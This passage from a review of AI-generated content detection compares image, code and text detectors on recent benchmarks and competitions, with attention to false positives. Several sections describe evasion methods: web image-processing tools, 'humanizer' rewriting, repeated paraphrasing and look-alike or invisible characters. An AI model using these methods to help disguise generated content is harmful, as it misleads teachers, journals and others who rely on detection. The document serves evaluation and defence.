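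General vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, were not trained for this task but did no worse than the released detectors on processed images. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the 18 that Gushchin and colleagues tested, reached an AUC of 0.622.

### Why the competition's results were so much better

REALIS gives the best evidence for why the competition entries did so much better than downloaded detectors, because it compares the same detectors before and after new training. The CLIP-based classifier went from slightly worse than guessing to an AUC of 0.823 on unprocessed Expert images, with no change to its design. Many of the detectors in the study by Ren and colleagues had been trained only on images from ProGAN or early versions of Stable Diffusion. The competition's teams trained in 2026 on images from recent generators, and the organisers took the training and test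 photographs from the same web collections and wrote the prompts for both sets in the same way.

The gap is partly because Ren and colleagues counted correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, while the competition used AUC. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most generated images at that threshold. In the REALIS tests, DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on one generator's images but caught only 35% of them, and LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on Expert but a recall of 12%. A better threshold would help these two detectors, but not one whose AUC is near 0.5.

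The teams also knew roughly what kinds of distortion to expect. The organisers gave them a program that applied 12 of the transformations, and TeleAI-TeleGuard added three more after inspecting the validation images. The researchers who trained detectors on REALIS deliberately left newer kinds of processing, such as compression by neural networks, out of the training. This may partly explain why the REALIS detectors scored 0.752 on distorted images while the winners scored 0.972, though the winners also used much larger networks and the REALIS images were harder.

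The competition therefore measures what a well-funded team can achieve when it knows roughly which generators and distortions to expect. Ren and colleagues' results are a better guide to how well an older detector, downloaded and run as is, will work on a new image.

### Processing and false positives on real photographs

Apps often shrink, recompress or filter images before they reach a detector. This processing can hide a generator's traces, and it can also add traces to a real photograph. Compression by a neural network is a clear example, because the network rebuilds the picture from a compact code, much as the last stage of many image generators does.

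In the introduction to *REALIS*, Gushchin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy largely to more false positives on real images. Their detailed results support this for vision-language models, which flagged more real and generated images as AI-made after every type of processing. These models became worse at telling real images from generated ones, but a test with only generated images would make them appear to improve. Conventional detectors generally flagged more real images and missed more generated ones. False positives rose most under neural compression, while ordinary JPEG compression, especially when repeated, mainly caused misses.

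False positives were common even on unprocessed images. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors trained on REALIS flagged an average of 16% of real images and caught 44.7% of the generated images in Expert. If 100 of 1,000 images were generated, a detector with these rates would flag about 45 of them and 144 real ones, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong. False positive rates varied widely, from under 1% for a few detectors to 59% for one detector on the real images in Expert.

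### GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2

Most benchmarks consist of photographs and generated imitations of them, but recent generators can also produce convincing receipts, forms and screenshots. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes all of these. It pairs 726 generated images with 726 real ones for each of two generators, OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2. About 30% of the images are natural pictures, 43% are documents and similar structured images, and the rest, such as news pages, mix the two.

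They ran four recent detectors and compared the accuracy with results on two older benchmarks, GenImage and the one by Ojha and colleagues:

| Detector | Older benchmarks | GPT Image2 | Nano Banana2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 92–97% | 83% | 81% |
| PGC | 91–98% | 57% | 73% |
| GAPL | 97% | 75% | 81% |
| IAPL | 96–97% | 70% | 72% |

All four did worse on both generators, but the new generators may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 × 320 pixels, compressed it again and blurred it slightly, and the REALIS results suggest that such changes alone can make a detector much less accurate. Some of the images counted as generated were real ones that the generator had edited in one place, for instance by changing a figure on a receipt. Most of the content in these mixed works may come from the real image.

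The exact figures need caution because some appear inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 61% of the images GAPL flagged in the GPT Image2 test were generated. With equal numbers of real and generated images, that would limit its accuracy to about 68%, below the reported 75%. They also report that PGC flagged 80.6% of the real natural pictures, which would be 24% of all the real images, but its overall accuracy and precision on GPT Image2 imply that it flagged only about 18% of them. The drop in accuracy is more trustworthy than any single number because it appears for all four detectors.

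A new detector trained on half of the benchmark was 88% to 96% accurate on the other half, depending on the generator and the type of image. It was least accurate on images of documents. The AI images in both halves came from the same two generators, so the test does not measure how accurate the detector would be on images from a generator it wasn't trained on.

### Ordinary image tools from the web

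Some people process images specifically to get them past a detector. In October 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, measured how well 156 simple image-processing tools, built from advice on public websites, did this. They used 105 generated images from five generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The table shows how many images each detector caught beforehand and what share of those a tool could turn into misses:

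| Detector | Caught before processing | Lost to the most effective tool | Lost to the average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 of 105 | 46% | 3% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25% | 5% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 67% | 22% |
| Park and Owens's detector | 48 | 96% | 22% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23% |

Most tools did little to help images evade detection, and a tool that worked on one detector often failed on another, so someone who doesn't know which detector will check an image would have trouble choosing a tool. The figures overstate the success of a single attempt, because Li and colleagues counted a tool as successful if any of up to five versions of the image passed. When they allowed combinations of eight tools chosen for their earlier success, every detector missed some version of more than 80% of the images it had originally caught, but this could take more than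 a thousand versions of one image.

The study includes no real photographs, so FakeVLM's 101 detections and its resistance to most tools could reflect good detection, a tendency to flag nearly everything, or both. The result for Park and Owens's detector is clearer, since it missed more than half of the unaltered images.

### How well people do

People's accuracy also depends heavily on the images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged images from a set of 120 difficult cases, taking about seven seconds per image. Their accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. Pavão had carefully picked the generated images, which came from Midjourney, so the result describes hard cases rather than typical ones.

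Accuracy was much higher for portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 85% and a median of 90% among adults who each judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. The participants had four practice trials with feedback and, unlike most people scrolling through a news feed, knew they were looking for AI images.

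*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 vision-language models with 1,667 of the adults on 198 of the same portraits. The adults' accuracy fell steeply with age, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 80.5% in their forties and 65.9% in their sixties. The best models released by June 2026 reached about 87%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, clearly above the youngest group.

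The models differed more in the kind of error they made. People correctly identified 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the generated ones. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones as generated, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68% of the real ones. Llama 4 Maverick called almost everything real. GPT-5.6 Sol's results imply that it flagged one of the 66 real portraits and missed about 13% of the generated ones. The models' answers were also unstable. When Kim and colleagues changed the four labelled examples that each model saw first, about a quarter of the images received a different answer at least once.

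Even the 85% that people scored is too low to justify accusations. They wrongly flagged about 14% of real portraits, so if 10% of the portraits in a collection were generated, about 60% of their flags would be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more promising because it wrongly flagged only one of the 66 real portraits, but with so few portraits, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 7%. The generated portraits all date from July 2025, before GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 came out.

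## AICD Bench and the detection of machine-written code

Detectors for computer code use much the same methods as detectors for prose, but code usually gives them less evidence. The best ones are almost perfect on code that resembles their training data. Many do worse than guessing on code in other programming languages or code written for other purposes, mainly because they flag human work as machine-written.

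### Why code is harder than prose

A programming language's grammar fixes many of the tokens in code. A Python function starts with "def", a name, a pair of brackets and a colon. A language model gives the brackets and the colon a probability close to 1 whether a person or a model wrote them, so they don't help to tell the two apart. Calls to libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, fix more tokens because they work only with the exact function name. Automatic formatters such as Black for Python and gofmt for Go erase habits of layout by standardizing spacing and line breaks.

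The formula that Wu and colleagues derived for prose gives a rough idea of how much more code a detector would need when some lines could equally have come from a person. If 70% of the lines in a generated program were like this, and lines were independent, the best possible detector would need about 11 times as much code (1/0.3²) as it would with no such lines, but many functions are only a few lines long.

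Most of the remaining evidence is in names, comments and small choices of structure. Here are two invented versions of a function that averages the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def avg(xs):
    xs = [x for x in xs if x > 0]
    return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0
```

```python
def calculate_positive_average(numbers):
    """Return the average of the positive numbers in a list."""
    # Keep only the positive numbers
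    positive_numbers = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]

    # Avoid division by zero
    if not positive_numbers:
        return 0

    return sum(positive_numbers) / len(positive_numbers)
```

Both versions give the same results. The longer one looks more like a model's work because it has descriptive names and comments that repeat what the code does. If someone removed the comments and shortened the names, the main difference left would be that its check for an empty list is on separate lines.

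Such impressions are also unreliable. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, print two short functions that their detector misclassified. A person wrote a terse one-line function that sorts a list and returns the first part of it, and the detector labelled it AI. GPT-4 wrote a function that adds up numbers, with a comment on almost every step, and the detector labelled it human. Chauhan and Nur suggest that the comments resembled a programming tutorial.

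### Classifiers, style features and probabilities

Most recent detectors start from a neural network, such as CodeBERT, UniXcoder or CodeT5+, already trained on large amounts of source code. Researchers add a final layer that outputs a label and train the network further on labelled human and AI code. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, also uses information about how values pass between variables.

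Code stylometry measures programmers' habits directly. A parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements are nested. A simple classifier then uses features such as the depth of the tree, the number of loops and the share of comments. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) started with about 30 features and kept two as their main ones. These were the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in the comments that are verbs, so deleting the comments removes both signals.

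Fast-DetectGPT and other probability-based detectors for prose can also be used on code, but code provides less evidence because many of its tokens have no real alternatives.

### Droid and the purpose of the code

In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million samples of general software, programming-contest solutions and research code in seven languages, including AI code from 43 models. They trained a detector, DroidDetect, on all the samples, and trained other versions on only one kind of code each.

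Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compute it for human code and for AI code, then average the two in proportion to the number of samples. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smaller version of DroidDetect scored:

| Trained on | General software | Contest solutions | Research code |
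|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest solutions | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

Scores fell less when the programming language was absent from the training data. A version trained only on Python scored between 80 and 89 on the other languages. One trained only on C and C++ scored about 97 on C# and Java, which have similar grammars, but 67 on Go.

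Orel and colleagues also ran five existing detectors without retraining them. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 77 across the languages, while the other four, including GPTZero, averaged between 48 and 55.

### Refined code and code altered to look human

Programmers often work on code together with a model, so Orel and colleagues made a separate class for machine-refined code. In some samples, they kept the first 10% to 85% of a human program's lines and had a model finish it. In others, a model filled a gap in the middle or rewrote the whole program. With this third class, the larger version of DroidDetect averaged 88.8 across the three purposes, down from 97.0 with two classes. It scored only 80.4 on research code.

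The collection also includes AI code that the researchers altered to look human, in two ways. They told models to write like a human, using various prompts. They also trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to the same task, rewarding the models for preferring the human answer. The two methods contributed about equally. The table shows how detectors did on these samples and on human code:

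| Detector | Human code labelled human | Altered AI code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 53% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 84% | 48% |
| GPTSniffer | 65% | 49% |
| GPTSniffer, retrained on Droid | 97% | 55% |
| CoDet-M4 | 38% | 63% |
| CoDet-M4, retrained on Droid | 96% | 51% |
| M4 | 40% | 73% |
| M4, retrained on Droid | 91% | 67% |
| DroidDetect, larger version | 98% | 92% |

M4 caught 73% of the altered AI code but also flagged 60% of the human code. GPTZero, which was built for prose, flagged human code almost five times as often as altered AI code. Orel and colleagues tested it on a smaller sample because of the cost.

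Orel and colleagues conclude that including a modest number of altered samples in the training data easily fixes the problem. Their results support this for DroidDetect, but the three older detectors still caught only 51% to 67% of altered samples after retraining on Droid. Retraining mainly reduced their false positives. DroidDetect's 92% also applies only to the kinds of alteration in its training data, so it may not hold for other kinds.

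### AICD Bench

In 2026 many of the same researchers published a larger and harder test. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, extended Droid to about 2 million samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models in 11 families. The additions include PHP, Rust and models that reason before they answer. They also include 50,000 human samples from a collection called The Heap and 100,000 human programs that a Llama model had rewritten. Detectors have three tasks:

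1. Tell human code from AI code. The training set contains only contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, but the test set of a million samples adds five languages and the other two purposes.
2. Name the family of models that produced the code, or label it human.
3. Label code as human, AI, hybrid (human code that a model completed or rewrote) or adversarial (AI code altered to look human).

The measure here is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one:

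| Detector | Task 1 (2 classes) | Task 2 (12 classes) | Task 3 (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.7 | 5.7 | 20.3 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) on word frequencies | 43.1 | 5.4 | 21.3 |
| CodeBERT | 28.6 | 23.7 | 55.6 |
| ModernBERT | 30.6 | 32.8 | 61.7 |
| DeBERTa | 34.1 | 12.1 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning step by step | 62.3 | 5.5 | 28.1 |

Every trained detector did worse than random guessing on task 1, and so did Fast-DetectGPT, which scored 45.0. The main reason appears to be false positives. A program that gives every sample the same label has a macro-F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is the share of samples that really have that label. Always choosing the more common label scored 43.8, so 78% of the samples have that label and 22% have the other. Always choosing the rarer label would score 18.0, and six of the simpler detectors scored exactly that. Those six must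 have labelled every sample as AI, because every detector wrongly flagged some human samples.

Orel and colleagues split the task 1 results by whether the language and purpose had appeared in training:

| Purpose | Language | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 63 |
| Familiar | New | 42 |
| New | Familiar | 20 |
| New | New | 21 |

As in Droid, code written for a new purpose hurt detection much more than code in a new language. The averages combine good and bad detectors (the standard deviation in the top row is 30 points), and different shares of AI code in the four groups may also affect them. Still, the paper's analysis of individual predictions suggests a plausible cause. The neural networks relied heavily on the standard openings of contest solutions, such as "#include" and "class Solution", and words typical of explanations often led them to label human code as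 AI-written. Contest solutions rarely contain explanations, but human researchers write many comments about their experiments.

Detectors seem to do better when only the generator is new. CodeMirage, a 2025 benchmark with 210,000 samples in ten languages from ten models, tests them only on telling human-written code from AI-generated code. According to Orel and colleagues, networks such as CodeT5+ reached F1 scores above 80 on it, even with unseen generators and paraphrased code. AICD Bench reports results for unseen generators only in task 2, so it doesn't give a separate score for code whose language, purpose and generator are all new.

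Naming the family of an unseen generator was very hard. The average score in task 2 fell from 14.9 for models in the training data to 4.6 for other models from the same families. ModernBERT, the best detector, correctly labelled 99.6% of human code. False positives can be this rare when the training data cover all the programming languages in the test. But ModernBERT also labelled 47.6% of the StarCoder family's code as human, compared with 0.6% of code from OpenAI's models. Orel and colleagues think StarCoder's code looks human because the models learned mostly from human code.

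In task 3, half of the test samples came from collections that were not in the training data. ModernBERT labelled 76.7% of the human samples as human and most of the rest as hybrid. It correctly labelled 72.2% of the adversarial samples. It labelled 39.1% of the hybrid samples correctly and 58.1% as AI.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, two general language models with no special training, were the only detectors to score above chance on task 1, with scores between 54.9 and 62.3 on a 5% sample. This may be because they had not learned the patterns of contest solutions from the training set. On task 2, their scores were close to chance.

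### SemEval-2026 and the effect of a threshold

*SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on AI-generated code, part of SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. The competition had three parts, much like the tasks in AICD Bench. For the part on telling human from AI code, the organisers again supplied only contest solutions in C++, Java and Python for training, 91% of them in Python. They also tested the entries on code in other languages and for other purposes.

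Yotkova and colleagues trained classifiers on features from three pretrained code models. With GraphCodeBERT's features, macro-F1 was 98.2 on held-out samples similar to the training data, but 25.1 on a first set of 1,000 test samples. With CodeT5+'s features, it fell from 97.5 to 49.4. A classifier that used the two comment features and a measure of parsing errors near the end of the code scored 64.8 on the held-out samples and 63.9 on the test samples. The comment features were much less useful than the pretrained models' features on code similar to the training data, but they remained useful on code in other languages and for other purposes.

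Some of the clues to AI authorship were accidents of data collection. About 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples were AI code that began with a line containing only the name of the language, such as "python". The models had followed Markdown, a text format that labels blocks of code this way. A rule that flagged only these samples as AI scored 5 macro-F1 points higher than labelling everything human. A student would probably delete the line, since it would stop most programs from running. Yotkova and colleagues used the rule in their analysis. Their final system, a decision tree with added rules, scored 67.4.

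Other entries also had trouble with false positives. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of CodeBERT caught 88% of the AI code in new languages and purposes, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found a partial remedy. Their detector, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, scored 48.0 at the usual threshold of 0.5. When they flagged only samples it gave a probability of 1.0, the score rose to 69.8, tenth of 81 entries on the unofficial leaderboard. The detector was better at ranking unfamiliar code by how likely it was to be AI-written than its first score suggested, but the probabilities it gave were far too high.

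Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored higher still, at 78.9. They trained a language model to answer with a single token for each label. To keep it from fitting the training set too closely, they balanced the languages, made only small adjustments to the model and went through the data once. The organisers' CodeBERT baseline scored 30.5.

### How much code on GitHub is AI-written

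In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written Python functions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website.

The researchers' human examples, about 4,000 functions, came mainly from 2018, before capable code generators existed. They added functions from later test collections because programming styles change. For each human function, one language model described the task in English and another wrote a new function from the description. The generators were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers then trained GraphCodeBERT to distinguish the human functions from the generated ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.964 on functions held back from training.

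They ran the detector on 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, counting only functions in which a programmer had changed more than 80% of the lines. They then corrected the flagged share for false positives and misses with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The estimates for the end of 2024 were:

| Country | AI-written share of Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
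| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

In the version that *Science* published in 2026, Daniotti and colleagues put the US share at 29%, based on 160,097 developers. In the earlier version, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%.

An AUC of 0.964 is close to that of the imaginary detector in the first section. If the GitHub detector had the same error rates as the imaginary one has at a threshold of 1.25, testing it on about 800 held-back human functions, a fifth of the total, would measure its false-positive rate to within about 2 percentage points. If the true rate were 2 points higher than the measured one, the US estimate would fall from 30.1% to about 28% and the Chinese estimate from 11.7% to about 9%. The ranking of countries would not change if the error were the same everywhere.

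The corrected US share for 2020 was about 0%, which suggests that the false-positive rate was about right, at least for older code. Misses are harder to check. By 2024 many programmers used models from other companies, and the detector was not trained on code from those models. If it missed more of that code, the estimates are too low. The study also covers only public Python projects, and many programmers in China use a rival website, Gitee.

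### The shortage of human code

Recent human code is as hard to verify as recent human prose. Code from 2018 can safely be assumed to be human-written, but it lacks newer language features such as Python's "match" statement, which arrived in 2021. A detector trained on old human code and new AI code could learn to recognise the code's age, and would then flag human code written in a modern style.

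Recent code labelled as human-written includes some AI-written code. Orel and colleagues included human samples from after the arrival of coding assistants when they built Droid. To filter the training set, they dropped the 7% of human samples on which a trained detector was least certain, then trained again. This raised the larger detector's score from 93.1 to 94.3 with four classes and hardly changed it with two. But a detector can also be uncertain about unusual human code, and dropping such code from training could make the detector more likely to flag the people who write it. When Orel and colleagues read the human samples in AICD Bench that every detector flagged, they found no consistent signs of AI writing, only differences from the human code in the training set.

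A verdict of "human" also becomes less reliable where AI assistants write most new code. In a project of 1,000 functions, 800 of them AI-written, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 720 of the AI-written functions and 2 of the human ones. It would label the other 278 as human, but 80 of those (29%) would be AI-written.

Most code in such a project is likely to be mixed work. A programmer may write the first lines of a function, accept a model's completion and then correct it. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* describes the functions in the GitHub study as created with the support of AI, which is broader than saying that AI wrote them. The detector gives each function one score, so it cannot distinguish functions that AI wrote from those it helped write. A watermark could mark a model's contribution without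 any human samples for comparison, but the grammar of code dictates some tokens, which leaves little room for a watermark. A company that wants to know who wrote which lines can have its coding tools log each accepted suggestion, much as Dycke and colleagues logged people's edits and prompts for prose.

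## How rewriting defeats text detectors, and how detectors respond

Most detection rates that researchers and vendors report are for text that nobody tried to disguise. People can try to hide their use of a generator by having a second program rewrite its output, and companies sell tools for this, often as "humanizers". Rewriting badly weakened the detectors of 2023. Since then, detectors trained on rewritten text have recovered much of the loss, partly by flagging more human writing as AI-generated.

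### Why a change of wording works

Text detectors rely mainly on wording, whether they measure how probable it is or learn its patterns from examples. Most content can be worded in many ways, so a second model can replace the wording that identified the text as AI-generated and keep the meaning roughly intact.

Changing a few words can substantially lower a text's Fast-DetectGPT score. In the earlier example, the log-probability of "tea" was 0.25 above the average for its position, and that of "cocoa" was 1.36 below it. One synonym as unlikely as "cocoa" would therefore cancel out the surplus from about five words as likely as "tea".

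But a rewriting model may replace one set of AI traces with another. When Baidya and colleagues had a small language model lightly rewrite AI text, every detector's AUC stayed the same or rose. Even after heavy rewriting, no detector's AUC fell below 0.857 on ChatGPT's answers. Whether rewriting helps an evader therefore depends on how far the new wording is from what the detector associates with AI.

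### The 2023 test of DetectGPT

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and tested it on the output of three language models. They set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. The table gives recall on text by GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

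| Detector | Original | Lightly rewritten | Heavily rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

By an automatic measure, 94% of the heavily rewritten texts were closer in meaning to their originals than an average human paraphrase is. Krishna and colleagues rewrote each text once without checking whether the result would pass the detector, so someone with access to the detector could have evaded it more often.

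The 70.3% detection rate, which fell to 4.6% after rewriting, was DetectGPT's best result on unaltered text. It caught only 14.3% of unaltered text by OPT-13B, a larger open model, and none by GPT-3.5 at the same false-positive rate. OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero missed most of the text even before it was rewritten.

### Searching the provider's records

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that doesn't look for traces of AI in the wording. The company that runs a language model keeps a copy of everything the model writes and checks whether a suspicious text resembles any of it:

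1. Convert each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and store it.
2. Convert the text in question in the same way.
3. Compute its similarity to every stored output and keep the highest value.
4. Report a match if that value is above a threshold.

With y′ as the vector of the text in question and yᵢ as the vector of stored output i, the score is

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|).

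An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase usually scores somewhat less. A lower threshold catches heavier rewriting but also matches more human-written texts with similar content.

An ordinary keyword search that gives extra weight to rare words worked better than the vectors. In a database of 3,000 answers by GPT-2 XL, it found 97.8% of the heavily rewritten ones, compared with 87.7% for the vectors. This is probably because a paraphrase has to keep most of the names and technical terms to keep the meaning.

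The search found 97.3% of paraphrased book-style passages and 80.4% of Wikipedia-style ones in databases of 15 million outputs, again at a 1% false-positive rate. It needs about 50 words of text to work well, and with 20 words it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

Detection gets worse as the database grows, because a larger database contains more texts that resemble any given human one. When the Wikipedia-style database grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, recall fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If each visit added one output and recall kept falling by 9.6 points for every 15-fold increase, recall would be about 63% after a month. They expect better search methods to prevent such a fall, and they estimate that storage would take only 5 terabytes a month.

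The defence also works only if the provider keeps records and makes them searchable. Each company can search only its own records, and nobody keeps records of what people generate with open models on their own computers. Offering the search also exposes users to some risk, because an outsider could submit a guess at a private text and learn whether the model had written something similar for someone. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving access only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches, and answering only yes or no.

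A match in the database does not prove that the model was the original author. A model can reproduce a famous human text, and Krishna and colleagues propose searching its training data as well to catch this. When a student asks a model to correct an essay, the database also stores a near-copy of it, so the student's own essay would match.

Five rounds of paraphrasing can also cut the search's accuracy by 75%, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). The survey adds that the texts may have lost their original meaning by then, in which case the search should not match them.

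### When the human texts change too

Most tests of rewriting compare altered AI text with untouched human text. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and paraphrasers, and formatting can add stray spaces or invisible characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi therefore made the same changes to both kinds of text. They tested nine detectors on RAID and a second collection, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

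Let H and M be the unaltered human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after an alteration. The usual one-sided AUC measures how well a detector separates Mₐ from H. The two-sided AUC measures how well it separates Mₐ from Hₐ. These are the results on RAID for the paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues had built:

| Detector | AUC, unaltered | AUC, one-sided | AUC, two-sided | AI texts caught, before → after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
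|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |

After paraphrasing, Binoculars caught fewer AI texts and flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, even though its one-sided AUC rose. The paraphraser rewrites all texts in its own style, which makes the scores of AI texts more uniform and pushes the scores of human texts towards the AI range. The one-sided AUC rose significantly in 31 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, while the two-sided AUC rose significantly in none.

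The 14% are not clearly errors, because a model chose much of the wording in those texts. Invisible characters are a cleaner test because they leave the person's words unchanged. With these characters inserted, the average log-likelihood detector also flagged 98% of the altered human texts, so the rise in its one-sided AUC from 0.75 to 0.996 does not show near-perfect detection. Its two-sided AUC was 0.58.

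The 2023 paraphraser lowered Binoculars' recall by only six points, so an off-the-shelf paraphraser no longer guarantees evasion. Rewriters built to evade detectors can lower recall much further. Shill and Nandi cite one, trained by trial and error against detectors, that reduced average recall to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. In their own tests, on texts from 2024 or earlier, the choice of generator usually affected detection more than any alteration to the text. Binoculars, for example, had an AUC of 1.00 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.43 on those of an older model.

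Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence. An evader can adjust a text until it passes but can't control how a paraphraser will later reword it, so a detector might do better by scoring paraphrases of the text. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 AI texts and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT. Detection got worse, because paraphrasing removed most of the evidence that the detector needed. The average AI score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 and the average human score from −0.24 to −1.68, so the gap shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on AI texts that had already been paraphrased.

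### Human drafts that a model has rewritten

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. Perrone and Romano built their benchmark ARB, published in July 2026, to compare this case with rewritten AI text. They started with 1,800 human news articles, stories and web pages. Each of four open models wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote that text, and rewrote the human original. The table gives recall with thresholds that flag 1% of the originals:

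| Detector | AI text | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Rewriting an AI text with the same model that wrote it made it little harder to detect. Human texts rewritten by a model were much harder to detect. One likely reason is that some of the person's wording survived, whereas any words left unchanged in a rewritten AI text also came from a model. Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts more than the AI ones, so the texts' origin may not fully explain the difference.

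A journal that used Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT to enforce a ban on all use of AI would miss most of the human texts rewritten with AI. If a journal allowed authors to polish their language with AI, the same detectors would still flag 15% to 31% of authors who had done only that.

Text from newer models may be even harder for probability-based detectors to identify. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two models from 2026 rewrite 38 passages by American federal agencies in an exaggerated AI style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, because they scored the rewrites as more human than the originals. On a larger set that included these passages, a general-purpose model called Jev, asked who had produced each text, reached an AUC of 0.94. A rewriting tool lowered this to 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev also labelled 24%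 of the human originals as AI.

### What rewriting tools do to facts

Wang and colleagues also examined whether commercial rewriting tools preserve facts. They used the output of 11 tools on 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles, from the October 2026 round of a public ranking. A program listed the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in each source text and checked whether they were still in the rewritten version.

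Twenty of the source texts contained such details. Depending on the tool, rewriting changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of them. Quoted phrases were preserved least often, and no tool kept more than four of the 15 word for word. Nine of the 15 were things like sample sentences rather than reported speech, so rewording them would not necessarily make the text false. When only numbers, dates and names are counted, the range is 11% to 58%, and ten of the 11 tools still altered at least a fifth of the texts.

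These percentages are rough. With 20 texts per tool, a result of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82%. Two AI systems checked the program's work, but no people did, and one system judged 16% of the flagged alterations in its sample to be false alarms. The program also missed some errors. When one tool changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, the program counted the 2 as intact because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

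Tools that were better at evading detectors did not clearly alter more details. The correlation between evasion and keeping details intact was −0.46, but its interval, from −0.65 to 0.08, includes zero. The two tools that were worst at evading detectors still altered details in 55% and 45% of the texts.

For *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) read samples from 19 rewriting tools and paraphrasers. They judged that eight kept the quality of the text, while seven often produced nonsense or distorted the meaning. Some tools inserted citations to works that don't exist, and a teacher can check for these without a detector.

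### Look-alike and invisible characters

Another way to evade detectors is to replace letters with look-alikes or insert characters that have no width. The Cyrillic letter "а", for example, looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code. The text looks unchanged to a reader, but the detector splits the affected words into unfamiliar tokens.

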